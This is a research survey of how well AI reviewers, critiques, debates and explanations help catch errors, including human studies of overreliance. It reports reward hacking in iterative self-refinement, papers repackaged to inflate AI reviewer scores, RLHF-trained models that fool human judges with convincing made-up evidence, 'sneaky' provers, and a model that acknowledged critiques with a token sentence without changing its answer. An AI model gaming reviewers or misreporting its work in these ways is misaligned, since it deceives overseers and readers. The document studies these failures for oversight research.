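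Xiang and colleagues read some of the changes to see what went wrong. Helpful reviews tended to keep the draft's structure and repair one detail. In one harmful review, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for tracking the median of a list with one that failed the tests. In another, it deleted a check that protected its own draft against an unusual input. The instructions may have encouraged such rewrites, because the reviewer had to produce a program every time and had no separate step for deciding whether the draft needed changing.

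A fix did not always mean the reviewer had found a mistake in the reasoning. In at least one case, Claude made GPT-5.5's program pass just by removing formatting marks that had kept the test software from reading it, which a simple script could also have done.

No reviewed combination beat Claude working alone. Claude solved 106 problems at about 23 cents each, while GPT-5.5 with Claude's review solved 104 at about 44 cents each. The review was valuable if the draft had to come from GPT-5.5, but a team free to choose either model would have done better to have Claude write the program without a review. The test covered only one pair of models on small, self-contained problems, and both developers have since released newer models.

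### Reviewers that reject correct work

A reviewer whose job is to find faults may report faults in correct work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a written requirement and a short program and asked whether the program met the requirement. Each program had a correct version and a faulty one. The models sometimes had to give only a verdict and sometimes also had to explain any rejection and supply a corrected program.

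The longer task led to many more false rejections. On one set of programs, OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct versions when it gave only a verdict, and 73% when it also had to give an explanation and a fix. Across all the models, nearly half of the explanations for false rejections were that the logic was wrong, often with no example of an input that would make the program fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the instructions.

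In November 2026, Farrag repeated the test with six newer models in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* and found a much smaller problem. With the longer task, the original models' average false rejection rate had risen from 41.9% to 60.7%. The newer models' rate rose from 14.9% to 20.3% on the same programs with the same scoring.

Some of the remaining rejections turned out to be right. Farrag found that the software for checking one of the three collections defined its tests but never ran them, so it passed every program that loaded, including 252 faulty ones. Farrag checked the programs against stronger tests, then found defects in 79 more that had passed those too. The wrong labels had made the reviewers look worse than they were. With the labels corrected, false rejections were 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% for the longer task.

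The newer reviewers accepted only about 1% of the faulty programs, and when they correctly rejected one, their proposed fix passed the tests 93% of the time. But when they rejected a correct program, their fix sometimes broke it. Of 121 edits to programs in which Farrag found no defect, 35 failed the tests or didn't run.

Suppose 10 of 100 programs are faulty. At these rates, a reviewer doing the longer task would reject nearly all 10, along with about 5 correct ones, so about a third of its rejections would be mistaken. Applying every proposed change without testing it would repair about 9 programs and break 1 or 2. That is a clear net gain, but finding planted faults in programs of a few lines is easier than reviewing a change to a large system.

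### Correct critiques that change nothing

In the code review study, the reviewer wrote the final program. Many systems instead send the critique back to the model that wrote the draft, where a correct critique helps only if the draft changes. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, mostly using copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In a pipeline, one copy planned, another wrote the answer and a third reviewed it. In a discussion, three copies worked on a shared answer, and all had to approve it before submission.

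The pipeline's reviewer was more reliable. Its error warnings were correct 86% of the time, compared with 64% in the discussion. But a correct warning changed the pipeline's next answer only 34% of the time, compared with 94% in the discussion. Critiques led to a repaired answer 5% of the time in the pipeline and 29% of the time in the discussion.

Ignoring critiques helps when the critiques are wrong. When the reviewer wrongly flagged a correct answer, the pipeline kept the answer 92% of the time, while the discussion kept it only 71% of the time. A system that acts on every critique would need a very accurate reviewer to avoid making correct answers wrong.

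Yang and colleagues then required the writing model to acknowledge each critique. Correct warnings changed the next answer even less often than before, 18% of the time, and the share of problems solved fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The model could meet the requirement by adding a sentence and leaving its answer unchanged. Anyone reading a log of these acknowledgements would have seen what looked like careful follow-up while the system was solving fewer problems. When the researchers instead put the critique directly into the text the writing model worked from, the pipeline solved 86.3%.

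The original pipeline beat a single model even though most of its correct warnings went unused. The single model got 57% of the problems right on its first submission, the pipeline 73% and the discussion 79%. After each failed submission, the systems got feedback and could try again, which raised the totals to 79%, 85% and 89%, respectively. However, the pipeline generated about eight times as much text as the single model, and the discussion about 13 times as much, so some of the gain may come from extra work rather than from review.

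The gap in the use of critiques was even larger in a smaller test with Google's Gemma 3, where correct warnings changed the answer 9% of the time in the pipeline and 74% in the discussion. But the ranking of the formats by accuracy changed, so the number of problems a system solves depends only partly on how often it acts on good critiques.

### Errors that several reviewers miss

Adding reviewers helps most when they miss different errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering or deleting text. The results cover 11 AI reviewers, including two commercial services. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a service called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

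The gain came from using different systems. Litvak also ran the general-purpose models three times each, and the repeat runs found no additional errors. A company that pays for a second review from the same model may gain little, although Litvak didn't try settings that would have made the runs vary more.

The reviewers still tended to miss the same errors. Seven of the 100 errors escaped all 11 reviewers, compared with about one in 6,500 if the reviewers had missed errors independently at the rates Litvak measured. Some overlap is to be expected, because several reviewers were versions of the same model. All seven errors were also omissions, which leave nothing on the page to look wrong. One paper, for example, was missing its statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions.

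Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the test can't show how useful the reviews would be to an author. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers. Some of the other comments may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but nobody checked. The 11 reviewers made more than 3,600 comments in total, no doubt with many duplicates, and anyone who pooled them would have to work through them all to find the 93 planted errors the reviewers caught between them. An AI judge also decided which comments matched planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

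*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes more directly. When two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to Agarwal's *Refute-or-Promote* (2026). On a four-option question, two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. The overlap was larger among more capable models, so better reviewers may make less varied mistakes.

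Agarwal's own work includes an extreme case, in which teams of AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) looked for security flaws in widely used software. In OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption, the agents reported a flaw that would let an attacker recover a secret key by sending many altered copies of an encrypted message and observing small differences in how the software responded. More than 80 agents endorsed the finding, and ten assigned specifically to review it agreed unanimously.

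Then a fresh copy of the model compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The attack depended on different responses to different wrong keys, but both wrong-key cases returned identical values, so the flaw did not exist. The agents had all assumed that the software would extract the real key from any decrypted message with the right format. That is true of the original message, but an altered message that happens to have the right format gives a wrong key. That key fails a later check, and the attacker sees the same response as for any other failure.

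A reviewer with different training might have questioned the assumption that the agents shared. In a later part of the project, a model from another developer found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that reviewers from the first model's family had approved. These incidents come from one person's project, so they can't show how common such failures are. The reviewing agents were also useful filters, rejecting about 79% of roughly 171 suspected flaws before anyone reported them to the software's maintainers.

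Reviewing agents also unanimously but wrongly dismissed a suspected flaw in lcms2, a library for managing colour in images, because triggering it seemed to require a file of at least 174 megabytes. Agarwal overrode them and had another agent search for a smaller file that would trigger it. That agent found one of 4.8 kilobytes, and the flaw is now listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

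## Tests in which text is revised until a reviewer approves

Most of the tests above checked answers against a known correct answer before and after review. In practice, people often revise and resubmit a text until the reviewer approves it. They choose which changes to keep based on the reviewer's verdict, so approval can rise substantially while the errors remain.

### How approval can rise without better content

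A reviewer can only reward signs of quality it can check. Suppose the company in the contract example has the writing system produce several rewrites and keeps the one the critic scores highest. Clearer headings raise a rewrite's score. After ten rounds, the summary has excellent headings but still gives the wrong date, because the critic has no access to the contract and so gives no points for correcting 31 May to 31 March.

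Even when a reviewer notices a fault, rewording the text may be easier than fixing the fault. If a report rests on too little data, its writer can spend months collecting more or a minute adding a paragraph on why the data are sufficient. If the reviewer often accepts that paragraph, a process that keeps whatever wins approval will tend to keep it. The danger is much smaller when fixing the fault is the only way to pass, as when a program must pass a thorough set of tests.

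Repetition alone can weaken a review. The reviewer in the earlier calculation approves 95% of correct drafts and 60% of flawed ones. In a batch where 80 of 100 drafts are correct, 86% of the drafts approved after one review are correct. Suppose the writer then rewords each rejected draft without changing its content, and the reviewer judges the new wording afresh. After a second attempt, the reviewer has approved 84% of the flawed drafts, and the share of approved drafts that are correct drops to 83%. After a third attempt, the figures are 94% and 81%. If the writer continues until every draft is approved, the share returns to 80%, the same as without a reviewer.

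Real reviewers would catch some flaws every time, however the writer worded them. But the writer could also use their comments to decide which wording to try next.

### Essays revised for an AI judge

Reward hacking is when a system raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model criticised each essay and scored it from 1 to 10, and another copy rewrote it. Both copies had the same marking guide, which covered grammar, depth of ideas, detail and style. The researchers then hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays using that guide. Three people scored each version, and nobody scored two versions from the same chain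 of revisions.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the people gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge rated the revised essays much higher than the people did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Only for grammar did the judge's and the human scores both keep rising. On the other items, the human scores levelled off after one round or later declined.

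A third copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the human ones. The model's scores became inflated only when it took part in the revision. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores appeared when the writer and the judge saw the same rounds, and it was larger when they saw three rounds instead of one. When one copy could see more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Its scores as judge were still too high, but the human scores were rising again by the end.

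The researchers suspect that two copies of one model with the same history come to misread the marking guide in the same way. The sample was small and both models are old. Because a personal essay has no correct answer, the experiment shows approval diverging from quality but can't show what happened to correctness. Giving every version to a fresh judge may not solve the problem. The fresh judge in this experiment didn't guide the revisions, and in a later experiment where fresh reviews did guide them, the scores still rose.

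### Papers rewritten to win over AI reviewers

Some scientific conferences have begun to use AI reviews, and researchers have asked whether authors could raise their scores without improving their science. Yang, Sha and colleagues (*No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, 2026) tested this with a method they call adversarial repackaging. They collected more than 500 recent, unpublished papers on AI that had received middling scores from AI reviewers, and built a system that revised each paper to get a higher score from a reviewer.

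The system could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, as long as it added no scientific claims the original paper didn't support. It could rephrase the methods and the analysis of results but had to preserve the facts. It could not alter the data, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results.

In each round, the system read three AI reviews of the best version so far, picked out recurring comments, and chose edits from a list of more than 20 kinds. It then produced a new version and obtained three new reviews, which a model compared with the reviews of the original. The system kept the new version only if the new reviews described clearly greater strengths without much greater weaknesses, and the overall result beat the previous best. It could run for up to eight rounds.

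| AI reviewer | Average score before | Average score after | Papers that gained at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

Across the three reviewers, scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and the method raised the score by at least one point 75.1% of the time. Choosing the best of several versions always raises the score somewhat by chance, but repeat reviews of the same paper had a standard deviation of less than 0.3 points, which is too small to explain a gain of this size.

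The reviewers' scores still depended partly on the substance of the papers. With both Claude models, the average paper stayed below a 6, the score for a paper just above the acceptance threshold. Papers with a concrete gap in their experiments, such as testing on only one dataset, stopped improving at around 5.0 to 5.5. All three reviewers are also well behind current models, which may be harder to sway.

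The papers' claims changed more than the description "presentation only" suggests. Yang and colleagues asked three people to compare 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which. The raters judged that 20 pairs had the same scientific content. For similarity, the experimental setup scored 1.93 out of 2 and the method 1.87, but the conclusions and main claims scored only 0.97. The researchers treat this as a difference in framing. But readers rely mostly on a paper's main claims, and if those became stronger while the evidence stayed the same, the revision made the paper less accurate. The ratings don't show whether the claims became stronger or weaker.

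Authors could also get part of this effect without trying to manipulate anyone. On some of the papers, the researchers ran a simpler system for the same number of revision rounds. It used a fixed set of common edits, such as strengthening the list of contributions, and was not told to win over the reviewer. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's scores by 0.90 points, compared with 1.53 for the full method, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.55, compared with 1.02.

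Switching to a different reviewer at the end reduced the gain in scores but did not eliminate it. On another subset, papers gained 1.42 points on average when the reviewer was the model that had guided the revisions, and 0.88 when it was one of the other two. The smallest gain was 0.13, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed papers revised for GPT-5-mini.

### Why praise was easier to win than forgiveness

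Edits that drew attention to a paper's strengths worked more reliably than edits that answered criticism. Reviews became more positive about strengths in 86.1% of rounds. They became milder about weaknesses in 68.4% and harsher in 31.6%. In 15.8% of the rounds where the overall score rose, the extra praise outweighed harsher criticism of the paper's weaknesses.

The reviewers often repeated a paper's description of itself. One paper proposed a way to measure how well a method simplifies complex data, and tested it on two datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first gave the paper 3 out of 10, objecting that two datasets were too few for a leading conference and that the paper lacked clear guidance for users. The revised paper called the same datasets "complementary data regimes". The reviewer then used that phrase in its praise, softened its objection to the number of datasets, praised the paper's "clear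 practical utility" and raised the score to 6.

Answering a criticism is harder than claiming novelty. A reviewer who doesn't search the literature has no evidence against a paper's claim to be the first of its kind, but a paragraph that explains away a missing experiment also reminds the reviewer that the experiment is missing. This is a plausible reason why such edits often backfired, though the study didn't test it directly. Some explanations worked. Of the six weaknesses in the first review of the paper above, three disappeared and three became milder, although the authors had run no new experiments. The second review added two weaknesses, both matching limitations that the system had deliberately mentioned in the revised text.

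The system kept versions that changed how a paper was framed more often than versions that tidied its prose. It kept 49.3% of those that repositioned the paper against earlier work and 44.9% of those that expanded the discussion, but only 27.8% of those with local improvements to the wording. The rate for all versions was 30.8%. These rates don't isolate the effect of each edit, because the system combined several edits in a round and chose them in response to the reviews. Still, they suggest that the most effective kind of polish is a favourable interpretation, which is also the kind most likely to mislead a later reader.

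### A single rewrite and a lighter polish

A single rewrite also raises scores, but by less. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a model a paper and one AI review of it, and asked for one rewrite, which cost about 25 cents. They call this paper laundering. They tested it on 60 papers with four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10 across the 24 combinations. When Yang and colleagues tried this kind of single rewrite on their own papers, scores from the two Claude reviewers rose by 0.33 and 0.25 points, compared with 1.53 and 1.02 for their repeated revisions. Most of the gain from repeated revision therefore came from continuing to use the reviewer's verdicts.

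The rewrites added emphatic words such as "robust", but also cautious words such as "may". Baumann and colleagues found that some rewrites also added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. A human checker could remove these interpretations, but the test didn't include one, so some papers may have gained points while becoming less accurate.

One wording can raise the scores from several AI reviewers because their preferences overlap. In the same study, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. People also have biases, but a phrase that one person likes may not appeal to the next.

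Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, had a model reword parts of papers by human authors while preserving their content. With 40% of the text reworded, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The increase is small, but it could matter to a paper just below the simulated conference's acceptance threshold of 6.

The same study also provides some of the best evidence that such revisions can bring real improvements. Li and colleagues revised papers using the AI reviewers' comments, and scores rose with all three reviewing models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 22 papers, they looked at complaints that the AI reviewers made about the original but not the revision. Revising the text couldn't have resolved 56 of these complaints, which included requests for new comparisons. People judged that the revisions had addressed 81 (47%) of the other 174.

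The revisions fixed many real problems, but about two thirds of the 230 complaints disappeared without a fix, so a missing complaint usually did not mean a solved problem. Some complaints would probably have disappeared anyway, because a second review of an unchanged paper also raises different points. Without a second review of the unchanged text for comparison, we can't tell how many disappeared because the new wording hid the problem.

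AI reviewers may also encourage authors to leave out warnings. Li and colleagues paired papers about the limits and risks of AI with papers that proposed new methods and had the same scores from human reviewers. The three AI reviewers scored the papers about limits 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. In the repackaging study, the edits in 44.7% of the first successful rounds included removing words like "preliminary". Such words can be needlessly modest, but they can also help a reader see which results to check.

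### Training on human approval

The reviewers can also be people, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues in which approval rose while correctness barely changed. The experiment had three versions, each with a different training signal. Two versions used reading questions, and the signal came from a model. In one, the model imitated people's judgements of similar answers. In the other, it imitated the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI systems. The third version used programs, and the signal was whether a program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this signal because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

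| Training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| The two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The trained models' mistakes were harder to find. On the reading questions, the models made up evidence both before and after training, but after training it sounded more convincing, and their arguments contradicted themselves less often. Their faulty programs were more tangled, so the judges gave up following the logic and relied on tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but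 it was clearly laid out, and its error was easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models for correctness, using the known answers and the full sets of tests, and had people judge the results on 160 questions. The share of correct outputs rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the training did not reward the model for explaining its answers well, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and many judges answered that they were unsure. On the programs, judges became more confident, and their confidence matched the programs' correctness better.

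Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Even without bugs, giving a model full marks for passing the two easiest tests encourages it to write programs that pass only those. The figures in the table therefore show what can happen when the training signal is poor, and are weak evidence about ordinary training on human ratings. The models were also small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters each.

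A separate study found that training for approval alone can sharply reduce accuracy, although its reviewer was a model. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve school mathematics problems. In one set of runs, they rewarded it only for how convincing a second model found its solutions, and with enough training the share of correct solutions could fall below 20%. The second model generally became harder to exploit as the researchers repeatedly retrained it on misleading solutions.

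### When clearer writing helps a reader find errors

The strongest reply to these worries is that AI reviewers are right to reward clarity because clear writing exposes mistakes, as in the faulty but well-organised program above. Yang and colleagues accept that clearer papers can deserve somewhat better reviews, but point out that their reviewers also rated the science higher. The paper with two datasets received a higher mark for soundness as well as for presentation.

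A higher score can't settle the question, because it doesn't show whether readers have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues measured this using a training method called a prover-verifier game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, predicts whether they are correct. Training rewards the prover for convincing the verifier of correct solutions when it has the role of a helpful author, and of wrong solutions when it has the role of a "sneaky" one. The researchers then retrain the verifier on both kinds of solutions, including wrong ones that fooled it, and repeat the process.

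People had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions long and eventually almost unreadable, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. Over the rounds of the game, by contrast, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these were only about as easy to judge as the original model's solutions, but many more of them were correct.

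Over successive rounds, the same process made the sneaky solutions harder for people to judge accurately, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound with one subtle flaw, such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation. Training rewarded these solutions for being wrong and convincing the verifier, so the clear writing that helped people when the author was also rewarded for being right made the flaw harder to find.

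The game worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were often correct but hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the prover could then predict the verifier's mistakes more easily. This resembles the shared misreadings that Pan and colleagues suspected in their essay experiment. Kirchner and colleagues didn't tune every setting for every size, so size may not be the whole explanation.

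Making solutions clearer also lowered accuracy, which the researchers call a legibility tax. The prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check while keeping the same answer. In a test with small, older models, the solver got 57.0% of the problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, while their version of the original method reached 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that their version of the original method didn't let the model reason before writing its proof, which could explain much of its low score.

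The translator deliberately changes the wording and leaves the answer alone, as the revision in the contract example did by accident. If the solver is wrong, a faithful translator will present a wrong answer, so the method's safety depends on a verifier that has learned to reject wrong answers however well they are written. The translated solutions became shorter and better structured during training, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could find the errors in them.

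## Experiments with people who read AI critiques, explanations and debates

People deciding whether to accept an AI system's output often get help from AI with that decision too. They may see an explanation of the answer, a list of its faults, or a debate about it between two AI systems. Researchers test such help by showing people outputs that the researchers know to be right or wrong and recording which ones people accept.

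### Two rates behind one average

These experiments measure how often people accept correct outputs and how often they accept flawed ones. Many studies combine the two rates into average accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right. This average can stay the same even when both rates rise sharply.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for a single side. They asked people whether claims about COVID-19 were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. After each person answered, OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for an answer the researchers had assigned it, which was right about half the time. The person could question it over three rounds and then answered again. Average accuracy barely changed, going from 61.4% to 60.0%.

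Separating the sessions by whether the adviser was right gives a very different result:

| | Agreed with the adviser's side before | Agreed with it after |
|---|---|---|
| **Adviser right** (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| **Adviser wrong** (230 sessions) | 39% | 63% |

The adviser was about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right, so the gains and losses cancelled out. In 140 sessions, the adviser argued against a person's correct initial answer, and the person gave up that answer in half of them.

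Average accuracy also depends on the share of outputs that are correct. If an explanation persuades people to accept every output, including the flawed ones, their accuracy will be 90% when 90 of 100 outputs are correct and 50% when 50 are. Researchers often make about half the outputs wrong so that they have enough wrong ones to study. An AI system in everyday use may be wrong much less often, so the acceptance rates for correct and flawed outputs are a better guide than average accuracy to what would happen there.

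### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two AI advisers argue opposite sides before a judge, who may be a person or another model. Supporters of debate hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally able opponent points out its weaknesses.

Rahman and colleagues ran 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions, drawing the judges for both from the same 68 people. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Half of the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical. Among the mainstream judges, both formats corrected a wrong answer in about 15.5% of sessions, but these judges gave up a right answer in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. For them, the whole advantage of debate was that they gave up fewer right answers. Sceptical judges became more accurate in both formats, with no statistically significant difference between the two.

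Carro, Mester and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), but used a stronger adviser, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They chose scientific subjects that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and very fast supercomputers. Each person judged one claim and reported their confidence before and after receiving the AI's advice.

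| | People | Accuracy | Confidence | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consultancy** | 80 | 51% to 49% | 57% to 73% | 18 | 16 |
| **Debate** | 92 | 41% to 58% | 58% to 68% | 4 | 19 |

Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate. Accuracy fell by only two people, which could easily be chance, but the rise in confidence was highly significant. More than 40% of people changed their answer, so they had clearly paid attention to the adviser. Debate also raised confidence, but by less, and accuracy rose too.

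The debate result is less secure than it looks, because the people in the debates happened to start with more wrong answers and so had more to correct. Their final accuracy was nine percentage points higher than in consultancy, a gap that could be due to chance with groups of this size. To test whether the benefit carried over to related claims, Carro and colleagues asked another group, after the debate, about a different claim on the same subject. They were right 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

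Consultancy is also a harsh comparison, because the researchers made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose an adviser was right 90% of the time and people responded to it as they did in the COVID-19 experiment. They would agree with it 84% of the time when it was right and reject its advice 37% of the time when it was wrong, for an average accuracy of about 79%. That is better than the 70% that people reached after debates, which they would match with an adviser that was right about 70% of the time. However, people with the 90% adviser would still accept 63% of its errors, and they could have reached 90% accuracy by always agreeing with it. A company that looked only at average accuracy would prefer the single adviser and might never notice that its staff were catching few of the errors.

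A company also can't assume that debate will work with a model as the judge instead of a person. When Carro and colleagues used models as judges, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. But it made no significant difference to several other models, and it lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### One-sided and two-sided explanations

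A written explanation can give a reader arguments with much less effort. It usually supports only the answer it accompanies, like the adviser in a consultancy, but a model can also write reasons against the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared the two kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.

The participants had finished high school, and the problems were difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian university entrance exam. This combination was meant to provide readers who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily solve the problem themselves. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and judged whether each answer was correct. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

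Five groups of 25 people took part. One saw only the answers, another also saw the model's full working, and a third saw a summary of it. The other two groups saw explanations that a separate model had written afterwards. In the one-sided version, the researchers told this model to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was. In the two-sided version, they asked it for reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might not be.

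| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Full working | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the working | 66% | 51% |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 58% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% |

Some studies give only average accuracy and the share of correct outputs that people accepted. If half of the outputs are wrong, the missing rate follows from those two numbers. Let A be the share of correct outputs accepted and F the share of wrong ones accepted. Average accuracy is then (A + 1 − F)/2, so

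F = 1 + A − 2 × accuracy

Another table in the same paper gives an accuracy of 58.3% and an A of 75.0% for one-sided explanations, so F is 58%. The same calculation gives 53% for the answer alone and 47% for two-sided explanations. These are within about a percentage point of the directly reported rates.

Both one-sided and two-sided explanations made people accept more correct answers, but one-sided explanations also made them accept slightly more wrong ones, while two-sided explanations made them accept fewer. Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided explanations lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and acceptance of correct answers by 6 points.

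The paper's abstract says that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the results don't support such a strong conclusion. People who saw the full working judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same as people who saw two-sided explanations. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who saw the full working accepted many more correct answers and no more wrong ones. People who saw summaries also did slightly better on both correct and wrong answers.

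The samples are also small. People accepted wrong answers in 52 of 96 cases with the answer alone and in 45 of 96 with a two-sided explanation. That difference could easily be due to chance, and so could the rise from 54% to 58% with one-sided explanations. The best-supported effect is that one-sided explanations and full working made people accept more correct answers.

Palod and colleagues focus on false trust, their term for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation, and was 43.9% for people who saw a one-sided explanation. People with one-sided explanations accepted more wrong answers, but they accepted so many more correct ones that wrong answers made up a smaller share of the answers they accepted. False trust is the figure to use for judging how far to trust an accepted answer, but estimating how many errors will get through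 requires the share of wrong answers that people accept.

One weakness of two-sided explanations is that a model asked for objections will produce them even for correct answers, as the code reviewers did when they rejected correct programs. The reader then has to work out which objections are real. In the paper's example, the model had correctly solved an integral, and the reasons against its answer were that someone might misapply a symmetry rule, make a sign error or forget a factor of one half. The solution contained none of these mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, report that in earlier research, explanations of this kind reduced reliance on wrong advice but also made people reject good advice more often.

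Readers' ratings of how helpful an explanation was are a poor basis for choosing between these formats. People called one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind. When they found the model's full working helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful. This doesn't prove that helpful-seeming explanations mislead people, because they gave the ratings after making their decisions, and accepting an answer may have made them more inclined to call the explanation helpful.

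### Verdicts and evidence

An AI reviewer can also give people material to do their own checking without arguing for any conclusion. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with fact-checking. They built an AI system that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict on whether a sentence from a Gemini model's answer was accurate. The researchers then showed different parts of the system's output to different groups of about 72 people each.

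The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the system had low confidence and its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time. Without help, people correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences the system got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong.

With the search results and selected quotations but no verdict, these figures were 79.3% and 64.0%. Only the first increase was statistically significant, so the evidence helped people when the system was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Some of the quotations may have been useful even when the system drew the wrong conclusion from them.

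Adding the system's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than those working alone. This is overreliance, or following wrong AI advice when the person would have done better without it. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy was not significantly higher than without help. People overrelied on the system even though the researchers had warned them in several places that the information could be misleading.

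Showing people only the system's verdict did not significantly lower their accuracy on the sentences it got wrong, but showing the verdict with a confidence score did. People may have found the verdict more convincing when something seemed to support it. The score reflected the system's actual confidence and was often low, because the system was least sure about these sentences.

One group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Seeing both didn't help people when the system was right or hurt them when it was wrong. This result is less favourable to debate than those of the experiments described above, but people here read only one round of arguments, with no replies from either side. The study gives no reason to expect placing two opposing reports side by side to help by itself.

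The study also provides good evidence that people and AI can do better together. The researchers used the system's verdict when its confidence was above 62%, and otherwise used a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence. This combination was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the system alone. When the people voting had seen no evidence, the combination was right on 89.3%.

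The researchers later ran another round with people from the same pool, who by then had more practice. Their average accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. For the difficult sentences, showing evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output with a confidence score now lowered accuracy, so help that suits beginners can make practised reviewers less accurate.

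Jain then led a follow-up on a wider range of tasks, including science questions, long documents and conversations in which one party might be deceptive. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people saw the two answers that GPT-5-mini considered most likely, each with a short explanation. Seeing these raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on 122 questions for which the model had low confidence. The model alone scored 37.7% on the same questions.

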